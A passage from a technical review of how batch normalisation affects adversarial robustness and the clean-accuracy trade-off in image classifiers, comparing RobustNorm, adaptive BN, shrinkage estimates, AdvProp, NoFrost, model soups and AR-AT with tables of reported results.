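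The mean $\mu$ and the range $r$ are computed from the current batch, and the experiments use $p = 0.2$. Dividing by the range is meant to limit extreme activations, which other work had linked to adversarial inputs. A variant for small test batches replaces the batch mean with a stored one.

With such a small power, RobustNorm hardly standardises its input. Doubling every activation leaves BN's output unchanged but multiplies RobustNorm's output by $2/2^{0.2}$, or about 1.74.

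On CIFAR-10, RobustNorm raised accuracy under PGD from 20.8% to 72.3% in a 38-layer residual network and from 51.5% to 79.3% in a 16-layer VGG. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under PGD from 4.4% to 20.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.6%. But ordinary BN with batch statistics reached 19.0% under PGD on ImageNet, so most of the gain there may come from using test-batch statistics rather than from normalising by the range.

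The CIFAR-10 results need a stronger test, because networks with standard training rarely keep 70% accuracy under a competent attack at a similar perturbation budget. The 38-layer network with RobustNorm kept 72.3% accuracy under PGD but only 29.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The two attacks limit the perturbation differently, so their results are not strictly comparable. A gap this wide could still mean that the gradients PGD follows are misleading, as Croce and Hein found in other defences. All five attacks in the paper rely on gradients.

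In the abstract of the journal version, Muhammad and colleagues describe RobustNorm as "first steps towards a solution" and no longer claim that the vulnerability disappears.

### Adaptive BN after adversarial training

An attacker who knew about the correction appears in Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier*. They took 50-layer ImageNet networks with standard or adversarial training and re-estimated the statistics at test time, a method called adaptive BN. If $\mu_t$ is a channel's mean in the test batch and $\mu_T$ the stored mean, the layer uses

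$$\mu = \rho\,\mu_t + (1-\rho)\,\mu_T ,$$

and combines the standard deviations in the same way. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives ordinary BN, and $\rho = 1$ ignores the stored statistics.

The table shows accuracy with stored and re-estimated statistics. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.25, and the attacks use each network's training budget, which is 4/255 for the $\ell_\infty$ network and 3 for the $\ell_2$ network.

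| Training | Clean, stored (%) | Clean, re-estimated (%) | Noise, stored (%) | Noise, re-estimated (%) | Attack, stored (%) | Attack, re-estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 74.4 | 11.8 | 31.0 | – | – |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 62.8 | 60.8 | 3.9 | 53.4 | 34.2 | 41.1 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 59.8 | 58.3 | 9.8 | 53.7 | 35.4 | 37.0 |

Re-estimation greatly improved accuracy under random noise. The network with $\ell_\infty$ training went from almost useless to within eight points of its accuracy on clean images. Its filters could evidently still extract useful features from noisy images once BN had suitable statistics.

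Under attack, the gains were 6.9 and 1.6 points. Nandy and colleagues designed the attack to account for changing statistics. They made ten copies of each network, each with statistics computed from a randomly perturbed test batch, and used PGD to attack the copies' average prediction. Using one copy instead of ten made little difference because the copies' statistics were nearly the same.

This attacker knew about the correction but only approximated it, using statistics from images with random noise instead of the adversarial images and not calculating how its own changes would move those statistics. A full attack through the batch statistics might remove some of the gain. The results with stored statistics also come from plain PGD, so the comparison changes the attack as well as the normalisation. The budgets are also in some doubt, since a table in the appendix gives 8/255 and 1 for what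 appear to be the same results.

After adversarial-only training, the running statistics describe adversarial inputs, so if the mismatch explanation is right, re-estimating them on clean images should improve clean accuracy. Instead, clean accuracy fell by 2.0 points in one network and 1.5 in the other. Errors in estimating the statistics from a limited batch may account for part of this drop, since the standard network also lost 0.8 points.

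#### Statistics that stay fixed

Nandy and colleagues also used adaptive BN with randomised smoothing to obtain guaranteed robustness. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. If that prediction leads by a large enough margin, no perturbation below a certain $\ell_2$ size can change the result.

Adversarially trained networks normally fail under strong random noise, which makes them poor candidates for robustness guarantees based on such noise. Nandy and colleagues re-estimated the statistics on noisy images and then froze them. With a noise level of 0.5, the $\ell_2$ network had a guaranteed accuracy of 36.4% against perturbations of size 1. They tested 500 images, with 99.9% confidence in each guarantee. Unlike the gains under PGD, this result does not depend on how well an attacker understands the normalisation.

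### Why the correction works for fog and blur

Re-estimation has had its clearest success with common corruptions such as noise, fog and blur. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, tested it on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. For each kind and level, they computed new statistics from only 32 unlabelled images. The accuracy of a 50-layer residual network with standard training rose from 39.2% to 48.7%. The best model of the time, which had been trained specifically to resist corruptions, improved from 58.1% to 63.3%. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network improved from 73.9% to 84.3%. Schneider and colleagues reported similar improvements at about the same time.

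If a corruption rescales and shifts a channel in the same way for every image, turning each activation $h$ into $ah+b$ with $a>0$, then re-estimating the statistics corrects it perfectly, because the new statistics cancel both $a$ and $b$. Benz and colleagues found that corruptions behave somewhat like this. In one layer of their ImageNet network, two batches of different images with the same noise had similar statistics, while clean and noisy batches differed more.

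Fog roughly fits the formula because it lowers the contrast of all the images in a similar way. In Nandy and colleagues' experiments, fog reduced the $\ell_\infty$ network's accuracy to 6.9%, and re-estimation raised it to 45.2%. Blur also removes fine detail, which changing the mean and variance cannot restore. Re-estimation still raised the standard network's average accuracy over four kinds of blur from 35.0% to 42.8%, but it lowered accuracy on defocus blur from 39.1% to 36.3%.

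Adversarial perturbations fit the formula less well because they depend on each image and its label. In the earlier example with 100 features, an attack reversed almost every prediction without changing any mean or variance, so re-estimating the statistics would not change them. An attacker can also respond to a change in normalisation, whereas a corruption stays the same. The gains on corrupted images therefore show that BN's statistics can be badly wrong, but they are poor evidence that wrong statistics explain adversarial errors.

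### Predictions that depend on the rest of the batch

Re-estimation needs a reasonably large batch of images with similar conditions. With Gaussian noise at level 0.5, Nandy and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$ network reached 11.5% accuracy with batches of 8, 37.1% with 32 and 44.8% with 512. A self-driving car might collect enough images of the same weather, but a service that receives unrelated photographs may not have a suitable batch.

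With batch statistics, the prediction for one image also depends on the other images in the batch. For example, an activation of 2 normalises to 1 if its channel has a batch mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, but to −1 if the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is the same. With a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, the ReLU keeps the first value and sets the second to zero. The network could therefore give the same image different labels in different batches.

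This creates a security risk when a service batches inputs from several people. Research on models that adapt to their test inputs, including *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), shows that someone who controls part of a batch can influence the predictions for other people's inputs. Estimating the statistics once from trusted images and freezing them avoids this risk, but the statistics go out of date when conditions change.

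### Shrinkage estimates

Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, use James–Stein shrinkage, a classical method for estimating several means at once, to try to improve the estimates from the same batch. With three or more means and normally distributed errors, pulling all the estimates towards zero by a suitable amount lowers their expected total squared error, whatever the true means are. This biases each estimate, but the reduction in random error outweighs the bias overall.

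For a layer with $C$ channels, let $\mu$ be the vector of channel means and $s^2$ the estimated variance of those means. With $n$ activations per channel, the corrected statistics are

$$\mu^{\mathrm{JS}} = \left(1-\frac{(C-2)\,s^2}{\|\mu\|_2^2}\right)\mu, \qquad \left(\sigma_j^2\right)^{\mathrm{JS}} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\sigma_j^2 + c\,V .$$

Here $V$ is the geometric mean of all the channels' variances, and $c$ is a small constant whose upper limit depends on $n$ and $C$. The variances need their own formula because their errors are not normally distributed.

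Ivolgina and colleagues prove that both estimates keep their advantage when the data contain an added perturbation. The proof assumes that the perturbation is random, independent of the data and zero on average, with extreme values at least as rare as under a normal distribution. Any bounded perturbation meets the last condition, but a real attack computes its perturbation from the image, so the perturbation is not independent of the data. A perturbation that averages zero also leaves the expected channel means unchanged, so the theorem excludes the shift in means that the two-domain hypothesis is about. The theorem also covers only the error of the estimates, not the accuracy of a classifier.

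The measured gains are nevertheless large. For a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, Ivolgina and colleagues report:

| Normalisation | Clean (%) | 3% random noise (%) | One gradient step, budget 0.03 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BN | 79.2 | 29.8 | 0.3 |
| Shrunken mean | 78.7 | 56.8 | 34.4 |
| Shrunken mean and variance | 80.9 | 60.7 | 42.7 |

More accurate estimates are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even if every position in an image had the same activation, the mean over 32 independent images would typically be off by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the error would be smaller if activations varied across positions. Clean accuracy also hardly changed, so sampling error probably did little harm.

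The variance formula could also help by making the network amplify small changes less in its lowest-variance channels, which Soleymani and colleagues argue are the dangerous ones. In a layer with 64 channels and 32 by 32 positions, the largest permitted $c$ is about 0.00012. If $V$ is 1, adding $cV$ barely changes a variance of 1, but it more than doubles a variance of 0.0001, so BN multiplies that channel's activations by a factor about a third smaller. This might explain the eight points that shrinking the variance added under attack, but not the 34 points from shrinking the mean alone.

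The benefit also varies between tasks. With batches of ten, a network that classifies brain scans had an accuracy under 3% noise of 71.2% with ordinary BN and 71.8% with shrinkage. The attack in the table above takes only one gradient step, so it is a weak test of robustness. Ivolgina and colleagues also report better results under PGD, but they did not use AutoAttack, which could help show whether shrinkage makes the network harder to fool or only makes its gradients less useful to an attacker.

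## The shift and the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152 classified 78.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly after standard training and 62.3% after training only on adversarial images with perturbations of up to 16/255. If batch normalisation's statistics cause this 16.6-point drop, better normalisation should recover the lost accuracy while the network stays robust. But no normalisation layer can recover all of it if accurate and robust classifiers need different features.

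### A trade-off that comes from the data

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the data alone can force a trade-off. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p \ge \tfrac12$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are drawn independently, given $y$, from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

The first feature is robust because a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change its sign. The other features are individually weak, but a classifier that averages many of them is very accurate. A small perturbation can reverse all of these weak features at once.

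The theorem says that if a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, then against an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of at least $2\eta$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs can be right on at most 19% of adversarial ones. At 99.9% clean accuracy, the limit is 1.9%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right on 95% of both clean and adversarial inputs, as long as the perturbation budget stays below 1.

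The proof compares two groups of clean inputs: those whose first feature agrees with the label, and those where it disagrees. Let $a$ be the classifier's error rate on the first group and $b$ its error rate on the second. The clean accuracy then requires

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b \le \delta .$$

The attacker subtracts $2\eta y$ from each weak feature, which moves its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. An attacked input with label $+1$ and $x_1 = +1$ now has weak features centred on $-\eta$. Clean inputs with label $-1$ and $x_1 = +1$ have exactly the same distribution. The classifier must answer $+1$ to be right in the first case and $-1$ to be right in the second, so it can be right on the attacked input only as often as it is wrong on the clean one, which is at rate $b$. The same argument gives rate $a$ for attacked inputs whose first feature disagrees with the label. Therefore

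$$\text{robust accuracy} \le p\,b + (1-p)\,a \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big[(1-p)\,b + p\,a\big] \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

The argument applies to any function of the input, with or without normalisation layers, even with unlimited training data. The attack leaves every feature's mean and variance unchanged, as in the earlier example with 100 features. It reverses the correlation between the first feature and the others, but BN handles each channel separately and does not measure correlations. A large trade-off can therefore exist even when the statistics BN measures do not shift at all.

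### From the theorem to image classifiers

The theorem does not show that photographs resemble this model. If they do, robust networks should rely on different features from standard ones, and the loss of clean accuracy should also appear in networks that don't use batch statistics.

Both predictions hold for the vision transformers of Rebuffi and colleagues, which use layer normalisation. Adversarial-only training at 4/255 lowered accuracy from 82.64% to 76.88% on clean ImageNet images and from 28.03% to 12.35% on a set of difficult natural photographs. It raised accuracy from 30.47% to 59.45% on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and from 47.94% to 55.76% on paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The robust network seems to use shape more and to lose some of the cues that help with difficult photographs.

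The size of the loss can vary, however. Xie and Yuille trained deeper networks on adversarial inputs alone. Going from 152 to 638 layers raised clean accuracy by 6.1 points, to 68.7%, and robustness kept rising too. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, while the same increase under standard training added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy. At least part of the loss in the 152-layer network therefore came from its limited capacity, which is not a factor in the theorem. Others have attributed the trade-off to a shortage of training data, since robust classification may need many more examples.

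### Tuning only the BN layers on clean images

Xie and Yuille tested how much of the loss in clean accuracy is due to the BN layers. They froze the filters of the ResNet-152 trained only on adversarial images, then trained its BN layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, recovering 10.7 of the 16.6 lost points. The filters of a robust network can evidently support a fairly accurate classifier of clean images.

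In the reverse experiment, tuning the BN layers of a standard network on adversarial images left it with 0% accuracy against PGD-2000. However, Walter and colleagues gained some robustness this way on CIFAR-10.

This result would show that BN accounts for two thirds of the trade-off only if the tuned network stayed robust, but Xie and Yuille report no robust accuracy for it. Results from related networks suggest that it did not stay robust. For example, the clean branch of Zhang and colleagues' Dual BN network had 0.10% accuracy under AutoAttack.

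Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, made a similar comparison using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with separate BN layers for clean and adversarial inputs. Switching from the adversarial BN layers to the clean ones raised clean accuracy from 87.93% to 92.84% but lowered accuracy against PGD-20 from 52.13% to 1.98%. These clean BN layers were trained together with the filters, whereas Xie and Yuille tuned theirs afterwards, so the result is only indirect evidence that tuning on clean images mostly trades robustness for accuracy.

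Tuning changes the statistics, scales and offsets together. When Nandy and colleagues re-estimated only the statistics of robust networks on clean images, clean accuracy fell slightly. A mismatch between the stored statistics and clean images therefore explains little of the loss of clean accuracy, at least at the smaller budgets they used. The gain from tuning probably depends on the scales and offsets.

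Networks that keep their robustness give a better estimate of what normalisation can recover. In Xie and Yuille's experiments, mixed training with group normalisation matched the robustness of adversarial-only training with BN and had 5.2 points more clean accuracy, a little under a third of the 16.6 points. Some of this gain may come from including clean images in the training loss rather than from changing the normalisation, so the share due to mixed or mismatched statistics could be smaller.

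### AdvProp and the cost of adversarial images

AdvProp, the training method that introduced Dual BN, shows that training on adversarial images need not reduce clean accuracy. In a simpler first experiment, Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image classifier, only on adversarial images with a budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. It reached 78.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.7% after standard training. When they trained on adversarial images for 175 epochs and then fine-tuned the whole network on clean ones, accuracy rose to 81.5%. For the larger EfficientNet-B7, the same schedule gave 84.8%, slightly above the 84.5% from standard training.

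They attributed the original loss of clean accuracy to a mismatch between the two distributions. But fine-tuning the whole network also removes any pressure to stay robust, so accuracy would be expected to recover even if that pressure had caused the loss instead.

AdvProp trains on both kinds of image throughout and keeps only the clean BN layers at test time. The table compares it with standard training and with mixed training that uses one BN, all at a budget of 4:

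| Network | Standard, clean (%) | Mixed with one BN, clean (%) | AdvProp, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

Sharing batch normalisation layers between clean and adversarial inputs turned a small accuracy gain into a loss for the residual networks. Separate layers made little difference for EfficientNet-B7, but they mattered more when Xie and colleagues raised the perturbation budget to 6. AdvProp then reached 85.3% accuracy, while mixed training with shared layers fell to 85.0%.

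Separate normalisation layers did not always improve clean accuracy. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network, reached 77.3% with standard training, 77.1% with AdvProp at a budget of 4, and 77.6% with AdvProp at a budget of 1. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples, even with the two distributions separated.

The gains were larger on unusual images. For EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp raised accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7% on the set of difficult natural photographs, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on images whose texture had been replaced. Mixed training with one BN reached 40.4% and 25.1%, so a good part of the benefit came from the adversarial images themselves.

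AdvProp separates the scales and offsets as well as the statistics. Rebuffi and colleagues obtained a similar gain without any batch statistics, using a vision transformer with one extra token for each kind of input. With 40% of the training weight on the clean loss, its clean mode reached 83.76% on ImageNet, 1.12 points more than standard training. A smaller transformer on CIFAR-10 improved from 94.63% to 97.07% when trained with a budget of 2/255, and to 96.34% with 8/255. Accuracy rose on all seven smaller datasets they tried, though not at every budget. On DMLab, a dataset of frames from a simulated environment, it rose from 55.66% to 58.94% at 1/255 but fell to 53.64% at 8/255.

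The trade-off remains because the clean mode is not robust. In the transformer trained with equal weights on the two losses, the clean mode had 0.01% accuracy under attack. Learning from adversarial images can improve a classifier's accuracy on clean images, but that accuracy falls when the same classifier must also resist attacks.

### Removing the normalisation layers

Wang and colleagues designed NoFrost to keep both clean and robust accuracy in one mode. It applies mixed training, with equal weights on the clean and adversarial losses, to a residual network without normalisation layers. To keep training stable, the network standardises the weights of each filter instead of the activations. This calculation uses no mean or variance of the inputs, so clean and adversarial inputs cannot affect each other's normalisation.

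Wang and colleagues trained 50-layer networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs, with ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. The last column uses a fast version of AutoAttack with only its two Auto-PGD attacks:

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy (%) | Fast AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, BN | 76.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mixed, BN | 59.28 | 13.57 | 7.80 | 6.23 |
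| TRADES, BN | 49.25 | 14.80 | 9.20 | 6.66 |
| NoFrost | 74.06 | 22.45 | 11.96 | 9.36 |

The paper's abstract gives NoFrost's accuracy under PGD as 23.56%, while its tables give 22.45%. NoFrost's clean accuracy is 14.8 points higher than that of mixed training with BN and only 2.0 points lower than that of standard training. Removing normalisation is not enough for robustness, since the same architecture had none after standard training.

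#### Stronger attacks

Rebuffi and colleagues object, in one sentence and without figures, that removing BN reduces robustness to stronger attacks. In Wang and colleagues' results, the advantage of the network without BN over mixed training with BN falls from 8.9 points under PGD-20 to 3.1 points under fast AutoAttack. The full AutoAttack could only lower both networks' scores.

Another attack, a version of PGD that adds momentum to its steps, left NoFrost with 36.11% accuracy, well above the 22.45% under plain PGD. The network with BN had lower accuracy under the momentum attack, at 10.28%, than under plain PGD, at 13.57%. Gradients may be less reliable for finding NoFrost's weaknesses, in which case any gradient attack could overstate its robustness.

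Clean accuracy also didn't fall steadily as the budget grew. Training against larger perturbations should normally reduce it more, yet NoFrost's 50-layer network had 69.87% clean accuracy at 2/255, 66.05% at 4/255 and 74.06% at 8/255. Unless the training settings differed, the network at 8/255 may have learned to weaken the attack used in training instead of becoming robust, as Zhang and colleagues' network with one BN appears to have done. Its high clean accuracy would then be a sign that adversarial training had failed. Its 9.36% accuracy under fast AutoAttack fits this explanation, although adversarial training with BN did no better at this budget.

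The NoFrost network at 4/255 is less concerning because its accuracy barely fell, from 36.14% against ten PGD steps to 36.05% against fifty. Two fast forms of adversarial training with BN reached 31.67% and 31.88% against fifty steps, with clean accuracies of 55.45% and 60.21%. Here NoFrost improves both clean and robust accuracy, but there is no AutoAttack result to confirm this.

#### Was the mixture the problem?

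Wang and colleagues explain the gain by the two-domain hypothesis, but their experiment with instance normalisation, which never mixes statistics between images, is evidence against this. In a 26-layer network, mixed training gave 52.65% clean accuracy with BN, 56.78% with instance normalisation and 70.13% with NoFrost. If mixing were the main problem, instance normalisation should have recovered most of the 17.5-point gap between BN and NoFrost, but it recovered only 4.1 points. Instance normalisation also lowers the clean accuracy of residual networks under standard training, but the drop was 3.6 points in Benz and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, which is too small to explain the rest of the gap.

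The baseline may also be unusually weak. Mixed training with BN lowered the clean accuracy of Wang and colleagues' 50-layer network by 16.8 points. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the clean accuracy of a network of the same depth by 3.2 points, at half the budget. The larger budget may explain much of the difference. The way each group forms its batches may also contribute, because running statistics that fit neither clean nor adversarial inputs would lower clean accuracy at test time. Some of NoFrost's advantage may come from avoiding this mismatch.

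### Moving one network along the trade-off

Dual BN gives a user two extreme choices, and several methods add intermediate ones. The simplest runs each image through both branches and averages their scores:

$$z = (1-w)\,z_{\text{clean}} + w\,z_{\text{adv}} .$$

Wang and colleagues tried this on their 26-layer network at 8/255. With $w = 0$, its accuracy was 69.71% on clean inputs and 0% under Auto-PGD. With $w = 0.9$, the figures were 57.08% and 6.27%. NoFrost reached 70.13% and 6.34% without the second pass through the network.

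#### Adversarial model soups

Rebuffi and colleagues avoid the second pass by averaging parameters instead of scores. They call the result an adversarial model soup, after earlier work that averaged the weights of several fine-tuned networks. If $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ are the two tokens of the vision transformer, the soup uses

$$\phi = \beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}$$

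and leaves all other weights alone. A user can therefore change $\beta$ without retraining.

| Weight on the clean token, $\beta$ | Clean (%) | Shape–texture conflict (%) | Difficult photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.25 | 56.48 | 13.39 |
| 0.3 | 79.74 | 53.36 | 16.96 |
| 0.5 | 81.49 | 49.14 | 23.56 |
| 0.7 | 83.05 | 44.38 | 33.72 |
| 1 | 83.76 | 39.77 | 38.37 |

As $\beta$ rose, accuracy changed smoothly on all three sets, and robust accuracy fell. At $\beta = 0$, robust accuracy was 52.19% under PGD-40 at 4/255 and 49.55% under a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack. Averaging the predictions of the two modes gave a slightly better trade-off but took twice the computation.

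Soups work only because the two modes share nearly all their weights. When Rebuffi and colleagues averaged a standard transformer with a separately trained robust one, giving the standard network 10% of the weight cut clean accuracy from 76.88% to 28.72% and robust accuracy from 56.19% to 8.56%. With equal weighting, the averaged network classified almost nothing correctly.

Moving along the smooth path changes one vector of 768 numbers and leaves all the filters fixed, yet clean accuracy changes by 5.5 points and the network goes from robust to defenceless. This network has no batch statistics, so where a network falls on the trade-off can depend on how it uses its features, even when no such statistics change.

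#### Telling the network how robust to be

Once-for-all adversarial training, which Haotao Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes the balance between clean accuracy and robustness an input to the network. During training, the weight on the adversarial loss varies at random, and small extra layers use its value to rescale and shift the activations. At test time, the user sets the weight. The method still uses Dual BN, with one set of batch normalisation layers for a weight of zero, which corresponds to purely clean training, and another for all other weights.

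Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, give the network the perturbation budget instead. Their threat-conditional network turns each layer's activations $F(x)$ into

$$(1+\Gamma(\epsilon))\,F(x) + B(\epsilon),$$

where a small network computes one value of $\Gamma$ and $B$ per channel from the budget $\epsilon$. These act as a scale and offset that depend on the expected attack. They add 4.6% to the parameters of an 18-layer residual network. During training, Hou and Liu sample budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, with extra weight on zero.

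On CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, accuracy under PGD-20 depends on the budget the user supplies:

| Budget given to the network | Clean (%) | Attack at 2/255 (%) | Attack at 4/255 (%) | Attack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.85 | 74.50 | 44.93 | 11.68 |
| 1/255 | 92.86 | 79.48 | 58.06 | 22.16 |
| 8/255 | 87.44 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |
| The attack's true budget | 93.85 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |

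The bottom row is the paper's main result, but a user can reproduce it only by knowing each attack in advance, because it combines scores from several classifiers. Quoting Dual BN's best score on each kind of input has the same problem. A user who expects attacks of up to 8/255 has to accept 87.44% clean accuracy. At that setting, the network still compares well with one trained only on adversarial inputs at 8/255, which had 84.07% clean accuracy and 43.10% accuracy under attack in the same experiments.

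The conditioning worked less well on a harder dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, a wider conditional network given the matching budget had 68.48% clean accuracy and 21.82% at 8/255, while a network trained for that budget alone had 59.82% and 39.61%. One conditional network therefore can't always replace a set of specialised ones.

Hou and Liu also report the average $\Gamma$ in each layer, which decreases slightly in all sixteen layers as the budget increases. In the first layer, the multiplier $1+\Gamma$ falls from about 1.03 at a budget of 0 to just under 1.00 at 8/255. Larger changes in individual channels may cancel out in these averages. The decrease is consistent with Walter and colleagues' finding that adversarial tuning lowers BN's multipliers, perhaps because the network scales down features that an attack can easily disturb.

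Tareen and colleagues' SOLAR gives users a choice of network widths instead, so its main trade-off is between accuracy and computation.

### Separate BN layers in training only

A user who cannot tell clean inputs from adversarial ones needs a single inference mode that does well on both. Waseda and colleagues designed AR-AT for this purpose. It trains with Dual BN, then discards the clean BN layers and uses the adversarial ones for every input. AdvProp instead discards the adversarial BN layers and uses the clean ones.

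AR-AT also trains the network to give a clean image and its adversarial version similar internal representations. Let $z$ be the clean representation and $z'$ the adversarial one. A simple penalty on the distance between them pulls each towards the other. Waseda and colleagues want only the adversarial representation to move, because pulling $z$ towards $z'$ could spoil features that work well on clean images. They therefore minimise

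$$\alpha\,L(f(x'),y) + \beta\,L(f_{\text{clean}}(x),y) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Dist}\big(h(z'),\,\mathrm{sg}(z)\big).$$

Here $f$ uses the adversarial BN layers and $f_{\text{clean}}$ the clean ones, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the three terms. The stop-gradient $\mathrm{sg}$ treats $z$ as a constant, so the last term cannot change $z$ directly. The small network $h$ predicts the clean representation from the adversarial one, which makes training steadier.

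An ablation measures the value of separate BN layers in a single-mode classifier. It starts from the simple two-way penalty and tests at 8/255 with AutoAttack (AA):

| Dataset and network | Neither: clean / AA (%) | Stop-gradient: clean / AA (%) | Separate BN: clean / AA (%) | Both: clean / AA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.93 / 46.50 | 82.47 / 45.21 | 84.35 / 47.96 | 85.51 / 49.30 |
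| CIFAR-10, wide | 86.25 / 41.17 | 86.60 / 42.04 | 87.13 / 47.31 | 88.27 / 47.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.23 / 19.66 | 61.55 / 20.15 | 62.41 / 22.45 | 67.04 / 22.25 |
| CIFAR-100, wide | 61.70 / 20.72 | 61.82 / 19.76 | 62.72 / 24.32 | 67.87 / 24.46 |

Separate BN layers improved both clean and robust accuracy in every comparison. They added 0.9 to 2.2 points of clean accuracy without the stop-gradient and 1.7 to 6.1 points with it. This is the clearest evidence that sharing BN layers lowers clean accuracy, and that a network can regain it without becoming less robust. The gains are an upper limit on the effect of separating the statistics, because the separate layers also have their own scales and offsets.

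Even with one shared BN, the network kept 46.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 7.03% for Zhang and colleagues' single-BN network at the same budget. Like their KL loss, the penalty on differences between clean and adversarial representations seems to prevent the collapse by itself, and separate BN layers add a moderate improvement.

Waseda and colleagues explain the improvement in terms of the mixture of distributions. Their evidence is that the distance between $z$ and $z'$ grows during training. They measure this distance for each image and its own adversarial version, so its growth does not establish that the channel means and variances differ.

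Their results also complicate the idea that conflicting gradients explain the trade-off. In the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient raised the cosine similarity between the gradients of the penalty and the classification losses from 0.06 to 0.68, yet clean and robust accuracy both fell slightly. Reducing this conflict helped consistently only when the network also had separate BN layers.

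#### Results at the same budget

The complete AR-AT method adjusts the loss weights automatically and applies the penalty at several layers. The next table compares classifiers that use one mode for every input, all with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They come from different papers, so small differences mean little:

| Method | Source | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-only training | Waseda and colleagues | 83.77 | 42.42 |
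| TRADES | Waseda and colleagues | 81.25 | 48.54 |
| Dual BN, adversarial branch | Zhang and colleagues | 82.77 | 46.19 |
| Separate statistics only, clean set | Zhang and colleagues | 89.22 | 42.95 |
| AR-AT | Waseda and colleagues | 87.82 | 49.02 |
| AR-AT with averaged weights | Waseda and colleagues | 86.44 | 50.28 |

AR-AT and Dual BN both train with two sets of BN layers. When both use the adversarial set at test time, AR-AT has about five points more clean accuracy and is slightly more robust. Most of its advantage in clean accuracy must therefore come from other parts of its training method.

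When a user sets Hou and Liu's network to a budget of 8/255, its clean accuracy is 87.44%, close to the 87.93% of one AR-AT run. Its accuracy under PGD-20 is lower, at 45.16% compared with 52.13% for that run, even though AR-AT needs no information about the budget.

Larger networks improve both clean and robust accuracy. With a 34-layer wide residual network, Waseda and colleagues report 90.06% clean accuracy and 54.03% under AutoAttack for AR-AT with averaged weights. Hou and Liu's 28-layer wide network reached 95.37% clean accuracy with standard training, so a gap of roughly five points remains even though the AR-AT network trained with separate BN layers. Capacity, the training loss and the features themselves are all possible causes.

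### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy falls on test images late in adversarial training while it keeps rising on training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter described the problem in 2020 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. It can distort comparisons between methods, because a baseline trained for too long scores lower than it could have. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs, and their adversarial-only baseline had only 43.10% accuracy under PGD-20, so overfitting may have enlarged the advantage of their conditional network.

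BN's statistics could contribute to a network being less robust on new images than on its training images. After adversarial-only training, the running statistics describe activations on attacked training images. If the network has learned to resist those attacks but not attacks on new images, its activations may change more under the new attacks, and the stored means and variances would fit those activations less well.

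There is no direct evidence here that the shift is larger on test inputs. Xie and Yuille, and Wang and colleagues, plotted running statistics that come only from training inputs. Nandy and colleagues saw gains under attack after re-estimating the statistics on test batches. A larger shift on test inputs would fit these gains, but the approximations in their attack could also explain them.

Averaging the weights from several points in training is a common remedy for overfitting, and it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Waseda and colleagues' wide network from 50.77% to 54.03%. This gain does not distinguish between the two explanations either, because averaged weights produce different activations and so need different BN statistics.

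To test whether outdated statistics cause the drop in robust accuracy, researchers could save a network at its highest robust test accuracy and again at the end of training. For each version, they could measure how far an attack moves the channel means and variances on training and test images. They could then replace the final network's statistics with ones from attacked images held out of training, freeze the new statistics and attack the network again. If robust accuracy returned to its peak, outdated statistics would be the main cause of the drop. If it stayed low, the cause would be the filters or the other trained parameters.
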